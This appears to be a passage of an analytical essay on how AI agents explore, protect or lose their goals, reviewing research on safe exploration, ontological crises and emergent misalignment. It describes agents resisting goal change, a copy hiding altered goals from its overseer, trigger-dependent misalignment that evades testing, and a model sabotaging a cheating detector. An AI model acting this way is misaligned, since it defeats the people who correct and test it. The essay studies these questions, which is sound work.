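Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything lemma. Their argument is like the one about slot machines, in which a learner had to allow for the possibility that the machine it had neglected was the better one, but this one applies to any computable procedure, of any length, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming back. If each press of the button has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

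The theorem needs the No Heaven Assumption because an agent already receiving nearly the maximum reward could safely ignore the button, since nothing could be much better. This exception matters little, because the asymptotically optimal learners that Cohen and colleagues review, including Inq, would try everything even when rewards were that high. Cohen and colleagues also prove a similar theorem for the weak standard, which applies only if opportunities for destruction make up a steady share of the agent's time.

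As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal. He later saw this as when he realized that asymptotic optimality wasn't possible for him.

### Whether a paperclip maximizer should want the guarantee

The Try Everything lemma is the best formal support for the exhaustive search argument. If an agent has to end up acting as well as possible in any computable world, and nearly perfect rewards aren't available, it must try everything it keeps having the chance to try. Reading each book once isn't enough, because a book that was useless the first 100 times might contain a trick on the next reading.

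But wanting paperclips doesn't give an agent a reason to want this guarantee. Suppose the agent expects to make a million more clips if it leaves the red button alone, and pressing the button has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. That risk is an expected loss of 10,000 clips. If the best possible result of pressing is that the agent doubles its future output, it should press only if the chance of doubling is above 1 per cent.

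The theorem therefore doesn't show that agents that only maximize expected utility will try everything, or that exploring will destroy them. AIXI maximizes expected reward over every computable environment and may still decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The theorem also doesn't establish when the learners it does cover will be destroyed. Those that explore rarely enough might last a very long time.

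The theorem also doesn't show that expected utility maximizers are safe. An agent that badly underestimates the danger of the button will press it. An agent that sees no limit to how many paperclips the button could bring might press it too, because a large enough prize can outweigh a very small probability of getting it.

### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues also looked for a weaker guarantee that would not require the agent to try everything. Their solution is to let a mentor explore instead. For a paperclip maximizer, the mentor might be an engineer who knows which furnaces explode.

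Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, set this out for an agent that works in separate episodes. They mainly want an agent with no reason to seek power over the outside world, so they also put it in a sealed room and make it care only about the current episode's reward. At the start of each episode, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor if the mentor takes over. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it follows the plan that looks best under its most probable model of the world.

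The amount of exploration is limited. Let g be the expected information gain from an episode run by the mentor, and let the probability of handing over be p = ηg, where η is a constant and p can't exceed 1. The agent gains this information only if it hands over, so the expected gain from the decision is at least p × g, which is at least p²/η. The expected gains from all the episodes can't add up to more than the entropy of the prior, which is the agent's uncertainty at the start. By the agent's own beliefs, therefore:

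expected sum of p² over all episodes ≤ η × entropy of the prior

If the entropy is 20 bits and η is 1, the agent can expect at most 2,000 episodes in which its chance of handing over to the mentor is 10 per cent or more. In the real world the limit may be much higher, because it also depends on the prior probability the agent gave to the true description of the world and the mentor. If that probability were one in 1,000, the limit would be two million episodes. But the limit is still finite, so the agent relies on the mentor less and less.

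Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run such an agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor would. It may well do better, because it can draw conclusions from its observations that the mentor would miss. But only the mentor's level of reward is guaranteed, so if no engineer would think of the trick with the steel, the agent may never find it.

The 2020 paper tests a version without episodes, called Mentee, in a simulated grid of 100 squares. Some squares give rewards, and others are traps that penalise the agent heavily forever. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than the mentor, although it handed over control on only about 7 per cent of steps.

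Mentee isn't completely safe, even with a careful mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it might draw the wrong lesson from what it has seen and so reach a destructive state while following its own plan. They compare the arrangement to childhood, when parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, hoping that by adulthood the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

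### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of learning in an environment with traps through the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only experiment by making the irreversible choice. It needs some prior knowledge or someone to ask.

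Having a mentor to ask isn't always enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's way of choosing comes from a class that an agent could learn if there were no danger. The agent can then ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

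The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward, in worlds with infinitely many possible states. The agent records each situation in which it asked for help and what the mentor did. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor took the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks for help if not. This method assumes that the mentor's choice in one situation is a good guide in similar ones.

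This works best when only a few features of a situation matter. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the agent may ask about 32,000 times in a million steps if situations differ in one feature, such as temperature, and about 534,000 times if they differ in ten. Plaut and colleagues say that their method isn't ready for practical use, partly because it assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly.

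An agent can sometimes do better than its mentor without exploring for itself. According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent in a world with finitely many states can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and always has some chance of taking the best one. The agent only takes actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state, but it learns which of them work best.

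In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor but can always do nothing. It has a policy that works in familiar situations, and it knows that the payoff can't change too quickly as situations become less familiar. Suppose a furnace is profitable at 900 degrees, and each degree of difference can reduce the payoff by at most 2 clips. At 905 degrees the agent can't lose more than 10 clips, but at 1,400 it might lose 1,000. It should therefore experiment close to 900 and avoid extreme temperatures.

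Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first situation it meets can have an infinite expected loss. But caution doesn't always work either, because the agent learns nothing when it doesn't act. If every situation it meets is far from familiar, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

Caution also has a downside when traps are rare. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested several agents on slot machines in worlds that might contain a trap. Agents that started with the wrong belief that the world was mostly safe kept playing a high-paying machine that was really a trap. An infra-Bayesian agent, which guards against the worst case instead of settling on one probability of danger, did much better. But when only 1 per cent of worlds were risky,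 it lost substantially more than the others because it was too cautious. An agent choosing between these approaches needs some idea of how common traps are, which it can't safely learn by trial and error.

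## Reading that may change the reader's goal

A trap can change an agent's goal without destroying the agent. A paperclip maximizer might leave the library working perfectly but no longer wanting paperclips. By the standard of its old goal, this could be worse than being destroyed, because a capable agent would now be using the steel for something else.

The 2013 discussion in which whowhowho made the exhaustive search argument included two examples of dangerous reading. In one, the theology student loses the faith they set out to defend. In the other, Gandhi could read the Necronomicon, a book of magic that H. P. Lovecraft invented for his horror stories. It might give him the power to help people more effectively, but it would probably turn him evil. The commenter who suggested this example expected Gandhi not to read the book.

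The student has probably given up only an instrumental goal, because defending Christianity was a way of defending the truth. But another student might have wanted the church to flourish for its own sake, whether or not its teaching was true, and stopped caring about it after reading the same books. An observer would see both students stop going to services, but only the second would have lost a final goal, which is the kind of loss Gandhi's book is supposed to cause.

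### Beliefs about means

Most of what an agent learns changes its beliefs about means. If a paperclip maximizer learns that copper coating makes its wire jam, it stops buying copper, and its final goal stays the same. The formula for expected utility shows why. Let U(o) be the number of paperclips in outcome o, and let P(o | a, e) be the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a after learning e:

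EU(a | e) = Σₒ P(o | a, e) · U(o)

What the agent learns affects only P. An outcome with 1,000 paperclips counts for 1,000 whatever the agent has read, so reading can't change the goal of an agent that works exactly like this. If a book contained a perfect proof that suffering matters more than paperclips, the agent would update its beliefs about how humans react to the proof and keep pursuing paperclips.

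whowhowho thought the word "better" offered a way round this. To become better at making paperclips, the agent has to become better at reasoning, and so has to prefer objectivity to bias. It might then see its own attachment to paperclips as a bias. But "better" changes its meaning partway through this argument. Yudkowsky points out that when a paperclip maximizer rewrites its own code, it asks how many paperclips the new code will lead to. That is a question of fact, and the agent never has to ask whether wanting paperclips is justified.

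He also explains why beliefs and goals differ here. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green, but might be blue, has a reason to check a sensor and change its mind if necessary. If the agent wants paperclips, it has no similar reason to make that desire depend on a sensor reading, because it wouldn't expect doing so to produce more paperclips.

### A goal whose concepts no longer fit

Sometimes the agent keeps its goal but can no longer tell what the goal refers to. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal is defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, or at all. The agent then has to work out what its goal means in the new model before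 it can plan. An ontology is a model of what exists, so de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

His solution is to translate. For each state s in the new model, the agent works out which states t in the old model it could correspond to, and with what probability φ(t | s). The new state's utility is then the average utility of those old states:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

With a good translation between its old and new models, an agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives. The reverse should also work, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatches by Kullback-Leibler divergence and looks for the translations that minimize their sum.

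He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five places. In the best translation from ten runs, the new ends correspond to the old ends, and the new middle place corresponds about equally to the two old places between the ends. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as one would hope.

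Other goals don't translate as well. If the agent had wanted to stand one place from the right end, the same translation would give the fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, even though the original goal is either met or not met.

A paperclip maximizer could have a similar problem if it learned that the world constantly splits into many copies. It would have to decide whether a paperclip that exists in two of them counts once or twice. Two agents with the same goal might read the same physics book, decide this differently, and start pursuing different outcomes. Neither would clearly have abandoned its goal, since the goal never covered this case.

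de Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. He suggests that designers could translate the goal into a whole family of possible models before switching the agent on, which would help only if the true model was in the family.

An agent can avoid such crises if its goal refers only to its own sensor readings, as AIXI's does, because a new theory doesn't change which readings are possible. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers want changes in the world, and the readings are only a proxy for those. An agent that wanted its camera to register paperclips could satisfy that goal by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano thought there was a significant chance that only some goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited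 resources, perhaps only goals about sense data. If so, an agent that wants actual paperclips may be harder to build than the thought experiment suggests.

### How the final goal itself could change

Reading can change an agent's final goal only if the agent's design lets what it learns affect U as well as P. Yudkowsky accepts that some agents' apparent goals may shift as they become more intelligent. He claims only that agents without this weakness are possible.

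Some designers have wanted an agent's goals to change as it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) refers to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey for agents that learn moral facts as well as ordinary ones. Suppose a sealed letter names either paperclips or staples, with equal probability, and a factory can make 100 of either. If the agent's final goal is to make whatever the letter names, it should read the letter, because otherwise it would make the right product only half the time. The final goal stays fixed, and the letter gives the agent information about how to achieve it.

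Now suppose the agent wants paperclips, but its design will replace this goal with whatever the letter names once the agent reads it. It will make 100 paperclips if it leaves the letter sealed but can expect to make only 50 if it reads it, so it should refuse to read the letter or try to swap it for one that says "paperclips". To address this conflict between an agent's present values and those it is supposed to learn, Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. For example, it could be designed to receive enough utility after each change to make up for the loss under its old goal. Such an agent wouldn't tamper with the letter, but it also wouldn't protect itself from a book that nobody meant it to read.

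An agent could also change its goal by accident. One commenter in 2013 asked whether a paperclip maximizer with goals B and C would delete C to save computation if B always led to C. Suppose its goal is to make objects that hold paper and are made of steel. It has seen only steel ones, so it deletes the steel requirement. Later it reads about plastics and fills the world with plastic clips. Its mistaken belief that all such objects are steel changed its goal, and reading about plastics revealed the change. Bostrom describes an agent that deliberately discards part of its goal because storing it takes too many resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter.

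Finally, any physical agent stores its goal somewhere, and whatever can damage that storage can change the goal. A file that exploits a fault in the agent's software could do this without containing any argument.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, it would later destroy the collection it now wants to protect. Omohundro therefore expected such agents to go to great lengths to keep their goals unchanged. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. He considers it even more fundamental than survival for software, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine. It matters little to a paperclip maximizer which machine makes the paperclips, as long as an agent with the same goal is still working.

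In Yudkowsky's version of the Gandhi example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he expects that taking it would lead to more deaths.

Bostrom lists exceptions. crazy88's guide describes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a driver finds you stranded in the desert. You offer a reward for a lift home, but you can't lie convincingly, and the driver can tell that you won't pay once you are safe, so he leaves you there. An agent in this position would do better if it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. A paperclip maximizer might accept such a change to obtain steel on credit.

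An agent may also have a final goal about what it wants, such as becoming compassionate. Bostrom adds that some people who don't particularly like children choose to have a child because they expect to come to value it for its own sake. People evidently don't always protect their final goals from change, though he thinks this may often be because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

whowhowho objected that Gandhi can refuse the book only if he already knows what it will do to him. A paperclip maximizer has no oracle to warn it, and if it refused to learn anything, it would never get better at making paperclips. The objection doesn't work against the pill, since Yudkowsky stipulates that Gandhi knows its effect. It has more force for the book, whose effect Gandhi can't be sure of. But an agent can refuse a book because of a risk, just as it can read one because of a chance that it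 will help.

### The odds on a dangerous book

Suppose a paperclip maximizer will make 100 clips if it doesn't read a book. If it reads the book and keeps its goal, it will make 120. If it loses its goal, it will make none. With r as the probability of losing the goal, reading pays if:

120 × (1 − r) > 100, so r < 1/6

The risk the agent can accept depends on what it would do after its goal changed. The limit is one in four if it would still make 40 clips as a by-product, but one in eleven if it would melt down 100 existing clips. Gandhi's book would probably turn him evil, so to be worth reading it would have to more than double the good he could do, even before counting the harm he might do with his new powers.

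One of the 2013 commenters proposed the simpler rule of stopping as soon as one suspects that a course of action could realistically alter one's fundamental values. This seems too strict for a book that would raise output by a fifth and has a one in 1,000 chance of altering those values. But the exhaustive search argument requires the agent to read every book, and small risks add up. At that risk per book, the goal has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 books and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000.

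Suppose the agent starts with an output of 100 clips, and each book it reads adds one more but carries a 0.1 per cent risk that it loses its goal. It should read 899 books and stop. Its expected output is then about 406 clips, although it has a 59 per cent chance of losing its goal. If it reads all 5,000, the expected output is about 34 clips, roughly a third of what it would make if it read nothing. If each book added only a tenth of a clip, it shouldn't read any.

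These figures assume that every book is equally dangerous, the assumption most favourable to whowhowho's claim that the agent can't recognize the danger. Another commenter noted that whowhowho's argument works only if goal-changing discoveries are very unpredictable. If the agent can predict them even roughly, it can avoid most of the risk. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 books account for 90 per cent of the danger, and the agent can tell which ones from their titles. If it skips those and reads the rest, its chance of keeping its goal rises from under 1 per cent to about 61 per cent.

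The risks may also not be independent, because the weakness may be in the agent and not in particular books. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent is immune, and that otherwise each book has a 0.2 per cent chance of changing its goal. The first book still has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing the goal, but the goal now has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving all 5,000. An agent that has read 1,000 books and finds its goal unchanged can be about 88 per cent confident that it is immune. To check that its goal is unchanged, it needs a reliable record of its original goal, because it might not notice a gradual change.

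### Models, copies and successors

Among other precautions, the commenters suggested that the agent could use a rough model of itself to predict how a book would affect it. This takes less computation than simulating its whole mind, and it doesn't create a second agent with a different goal. But a simpler model leaves out parts of the agent, and the book may affect one of those parts. The model is therefore more useful for sorting books into safer and riskier kinds than for showing that a particular book is safe.

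The agent could also make a copy of itself that has no access to its own software or the outside world, and have the copy read each book first. If this caught 99 per cent of the dangerous books, the risk per book would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, and the agent would have about a 95 per cent chance of reading 5,000 books with its goal unchanged.

One commenter proposed stopping the copy as soon as it decided what changes to make to itself. Another objected that the agent would have to let the copy carry out the changes to find out whether the new design was more efficient. This is right if the agent wants to know how well the new design works, but if it only wants to know whether the copy still wants paperclips, it may be able to stop the copy sooner. However, some changes might appear only after months, or after the copy has read several other books. The agent could keep the copy 100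 books ahead of itself to catch delayed effects, but it would miss any that take more than 100 books to appear.

A copy that no longer wanted paperclips might also have a reason to hide the change, because the agent would probably switch it off. So the agent shouldn't rely only on asking the copy what it wants. It could examine the copy's code, or give the copy choices without letting it know that they are a test. The agent could also avoid reading the book by having the copy pass on only the useful trick, then test the trick on a small batch of wire. But a hostile copy might choose a trick that worked on small batches and ruined large ones.

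A more ambitious suggestion was that the agent should learn how to build a successor whose goal can't change, and then hand over to it. Suppose this research requires 200 books, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of changing the agent's goal. The agent has about an 82 per cent chance of keeping its goal through the research, and the successor can then read the rest of the library safely. That is far better than reading 5,000 books unprotected, but the agent is still vulnerable during the research.

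Yudkowsky reports progress on designs for agents that keep their preferences when they modify themselves. As of early 2017, the most advanced designs needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size 5 took 2 to the power of 32 steps, or about 4 billion, one of size 6 would take 2 to the power of 64, about 18 billion billion. The modified agent would also need some way to translate its goal when its model of the world changed. If it could never reinterpret the goal, the goal might become meaningless after the first ontological crisis, but too much freedom to reinterpret it would allow the changes in preferences that the design was meant to prevent.

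### Competitors that read everything

A cautious agent may keep its goal and still lose to agents that take more risks. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead directly to more intelligence and options have an advantage. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and doesn't claim that intelligence makes agents kind. But a paperclip maximizer has to keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory of the world and resist any change to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. Competitors without these burdens may overtake it.

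The usual answer is that a paperclip maximizer can do research as a means to making paperclips and work just as hard at it. The essay argues that this explains how the agent could behave well for a while, but not whether its goal would survive repeated competition and changes of theory.

Suppose equal numbers of cautious and bold agents start with equal resources. The cautious agents avoid risky knowledge, and their resources grow by 2 per cent a year. The bold agents read everything, and their resources grow by 3 per cent a year, but each has a 1 per cent chance a year of ceasing to want paperclips. Its resources keep growing at the same rate if that happens. After 100 years, the bold agents hold about 73 per cent of all resources. Nearly two thirds of them have stopped wanting paperclips, and those agents hold about 46 per cent of all resources. The bold agents that still want paperclips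 hold slightly less than the cautious agents.

Selection has therefore favoured bold reading, but it hasn't given the original goal any advantage. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to copy its competitors if falling behind would stop it making paperclips, but not just because agents like them will own most of the world. If refusing the book in the earlier example gives the agent an even chance of being driven out of business by its rivals, refusing is worth 50 clips instead of 100. The agent should then read the book as long as the risk to its goal is below about 58 per cent.

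An agent without rivals can be more careful. Bostrom notes that if such an agent wasn't sure it would remain stable, it might leave certain technologies undeveloped because they could threaten its stability. The essay presents this kind of agent as the strongest objection to its case, since a foolish goal would need to win only once. Its reply is that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unfamiliar threats. That seems true, but an agent could do these things for the sake of paperclips. A reader of the essay also doubted that selection favours intelligence as such, because ants are very successful, and small programs that copied themselves quickly might crowd out much cleverer ones.

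### What retraining does to language models

The essay proposes some tests of its view. For example, evidence that increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world would count against it. Present language models don't provide a clear test because they don't store their goal separately from their knowledge. Training adjusts billions of numbers called weights, which determine both what a model knows and how it behaves.

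Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set of questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions.

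The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned, so the information in the code wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. The misalignment also depended on training that rewarded the model for giving insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it and might come to harm.

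Another of their models learned to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. Its answers to other questions were also misaligned only when the trigger was present. This is a problem for the plan to test isolated copies, because a copy tested without the trigger would appear unchanged.

Later work found the effect in other settings. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating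 was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider effects. When Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

It is less clear whether these models acquired new final goals. GPT-4o still gave ordinary answers most of the time, which would be surprising if it had a settled goal of enslaving humanity. Researchers at OpenAI traced much of the effect to internal patterns associated with villainous characters, and found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. The fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to play a character it could already play. Even so, the results suggest that an agent can't safely assume that training itself in one narrow skill will leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

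Unlike fine-tuning, reading a document leaves a language model's weights unchanged, and the document stops affecting the model once it starts afresh without the text. Reading can still change the model's behaviour while the text is present. Nikita Afonin and colleagues (2025) showed three leading models examples of narrowly bad behaviour without retraining them. With 64 examples, the models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2 and 17 per cent of the time, and with 256 the rate reached 58 per cent in one case.

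A paperclip maximizer built like these models could therefore read a risky book, write down the trick with the steel, and start again with only the note. The note might still carry some of the danger, but the agent could check a few lines much more easily than a whole book. If it retrained itself on everything it read, it would need to keep its old weights to be able to undo the change, and if a book had changed its goal, it might not want to restore them.

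## Language-model agents deciding when to stop looking

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so an agent built on one can't take in a whole library at once. Instead, it works in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to search for a phrase or open a file, and a program runs the command and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the context and either writes another command or gives its answer.

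Each of these calls usually takes more computation than the last, because the model processes the whole context again. If every result adds 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the agent has processed 55,000 tokens after ten calls and 210,000 after 20, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the processing. The results also use up space in the context, and an irrelevant detail in one of them may mislead the agent.

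### Searching past the answer

Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, studied how long language-model agents keep looking after they have seen enough. They gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, questions about how large codebases work. The questions came from two benchmarks, SWE-QA-Pro (260 questions) and SWE-QA (720 questions). The agents could search for text, view files and run read-only commands, and could take at most 30 steps before answering.

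The researchers forced each agent to answer after every step and had another model score each answer against a reference. They call the earliest step with the highest score the golden step, and they count every later call as over-exploration. In one run, the answer after the third call scored higher than the answer the agent gave after 26 more calls. Average scores levelled off while many agents were still searching.

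Finding the golden step takes hindsight. After its third call, an agent can't know whether another will improve its answer, so a fourth may be reasonable even if it doesn't help. The definition also doesn't account for the cost of calls. If an agent's answer scored 40 after five calls and 41 after 20, its golden step would be the 20th, but an agent that had to pay for its calls might prefer to stop at five.

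Training results give a better estimate of how many calls the agents could do without. Choi and colleagues cut off each run in the training data at its golden step, added a short note explaining why the agent now had enough information, and fine-tuned the agent with extra weight on that note. On SWE-QA-Pro, Qwen3 then averaged 12.2 calls instead of 18.1, and its score stayed at about 31 out of 50. Ministral went from 14.7 calls to 12.9 and lost about one point. Qwen3 thus seems able to do without about a third of its calls and Ministral about an eighth, though each figure comes from a single training run.

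An agent can also learn to search too much by imitating a better one. Qwen3 scored 37.1 but made 22.7 calls after fine-tuning on 1,000 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model. When it was trained on the same runs cut off at their golden steps, it made 16.7 calls and kept about four fifths of the improvement. On SWE-QA it kept about two thirds, and its score fell most on completeness. An agent that answers as soon as it can may leave out things that a longer search would have found.

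Simpler ways of limiting the search did worse. When the prompt included the number of calls remaining, Qwen3 made 44 per cent more calls on SWE-QA-Pro, because the prompt also included advice to search broadly while the budget was high. Asking a stronger model after every step whether Qwen3 had seen enough reduced its calls by 16 per cent, but this metareasoning raised the total cost by half. Training Ministral on runs cut off halfway, regardless of their content, reduced its calls to 6.8 and lowered its score by six points.

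### Learning when to stop asking

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model solely to decide when to stop asking questions. A simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and after each answer the model decides whether to continue. When it stops, a separate model makes a diagnosis from the conversation so far. The researchers could request this diagnosis at any point, so they knew how the chance of a correct diagnosis changed with each answer.

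A model trained on ordinary examples of good stopping might learn the wrong lesson, such as stopping whenever a conversation is long. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this with pairs of examples. They found conversations in which the answer to the last question raised the diagnostic success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled them "terminate". They then replaced that question with one that left the success rate below 30 per cent, and labelled the result "continue". Both conversations in a pair have the same number of questions and differ only in whether the patient has revealed the decisive fact. Each example also included a written reason for the decision.

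The trained model made better use of its questions than a rule that always asks a fixed number, set to match the model's average. The original model and one with ordinary fine-tuning did only about as well as the rule, and they did worse on skin diseases, which were outside the training data. The trained model still had an advantage there, but a smaller one. In three sample conversations, the original model rarely stopped, no matter how much the patient had revealed, while ordinary fine-tuning mainly taught it to stop as the conversation got longer.

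The written reasons had a mixed effect. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could tell conversations with enough information from altered ones without it. The original model was right 57 per cent of the time, a model trained on the pairs alone 85 per cent, and one trained on the pairs with reasons 66 per cent. They suspect that the model trained without reasons had overfitted to this kind of example. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity was right 77 per cent of the time for the model with reasons and 65 per cent for the one without. But the classifier test used only about 30 conversations, so the difference could easily be chance.

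The method also helped a small model solve more problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with less written reasoning. Here the model was deciding when to stop thinking, and didn't collect any new facts.

In both settings, the model must decide before knowing what another question or line of thought would bring. It can evidently learn to make this decision better than a fixed rule does, which counts against the idea that nobody can judge information before having it. But the medical training pairs came from conversations with a clear turning point. An agent reading about brittle steel might learn a little from every paper without ever reaching such a point.

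### Finishing the job without learning the place

Other experiments suggest that agents look too little. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 30 text games with up to 20 rooms, some behind locked doors. In its method, called Task2Quiz, agents first attempted 224 tasks, chosen so that completing them all would take an agent through every room and object it could reach. The agents then took a quiz of 1,967 questions, such as where the apple is, which key fits a lock or whether a box is locked. The table gives percentages for agents that kept their full history in context.

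| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz overall | Locations | Hidden properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but did best on the quiz. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows about its surroundings. However, the comparison between models isn't entirely fair, because the correct answers depend on what each agent could observe. If an agent never had the chance to observe a fact, the correct answer to a question about it is that the agent can't tell. An agent that saw less may therefore have easier answers to give.

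Liu and colleagues say the main bottleneck is a lack of exploration, because the agents did worst on hidden properties. An agent can find out that a box is locked only by trying to open it, and it has no reason to try unless a task requires it. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The quiz doesn't count unobserved facts against an agent, so some errors may come from failing to notice or remember what it saw, or from guessing when it should have said it couldn't tell. Adding a separate memory system often lowered scores, perhaps because the summaries left out details.

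Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration more directly. They placed agents in a simulated household, a science laboratory and a crafting game, gave them no task, and told them to explore for up to 100 steps. They calculated how much of a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions each agent had found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent on average. After training that rewarded it only for completing tasks, it found 18.8 per cent. In one simulated bedroom, an agent trained this way stopped after its first look around.

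This may be mostly a weakness of small models, since Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent. The quality of the exploration also affected later work. When the researchers gave each explorer's notes to the same Qwen3-4B agent before its tasks, Claude's notes raised the agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2. In the household, notes from only ten steps did harm even when the explorer had special training. Sparse notes take up context and may mislead the agent.

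Ye and colleagues then trained agents on a mix of tasks and free exploration, with one exploration run for every five task runs and a reward for covering more of the list. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 73.9 per cent when trained on tasks alone, 77.2 per cent when trained on the mix, and 79.5 per cent when it also explored before each task. More than half the gain therefore came without exploration before tasks. This may be partly because the agents had learned to try something else when an action failed. In failed attempts, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63 to 25 per cent.

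Exploration can also take up too much of the training. With ten exploration runs for every task run, success in the household fell to 60.9 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for training on tasks alone. Exploring before a task takes time. In the bedroom, a trained explorer took 49 steps to find 87 per cent of the list. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are often too large to explore fully in advance.

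### Known questions and later ones

An agent can search too long for one answer and still learn too little to answer the next question, because its extra calls may go over the same few files or add detail that the first question doesn't need. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, designed two tests around this difference. In one, an agent searches a computer system to answer given questions. In the other, it explores the system first, knowing that questions will follow but not what they will be.

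Suppose a paperclip maximizer is searching a factory's files to find out why a press jams, and finds the answer in the third file. Opening another file would use resources worth one clip, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the file contains something that will save 30 clips on a later job. The agent should open the file, because its contents are worth 1.5 clips on average. Opening it would be over-exploration by the standard of Choi and colleagues, because it doesn't improve the answer about the press. It would also be a waste for an agent with no later jobs.

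The same reasoning applies to exploring before a task. If a tour of the factory takes 50 steps and saves eight on every later job, the agent recovers those steps by the seventh job. An agent with only three jobs ahead should skip the tour. A paperclip maximizer probably has many jobs ahead, but it can still be selective about what it explores. The coverage score of Ye and colleagues weights every item on the list equally, but knowing how the press works is more useful to a paperclip maximizer than knowing what is in every canteen drawer.

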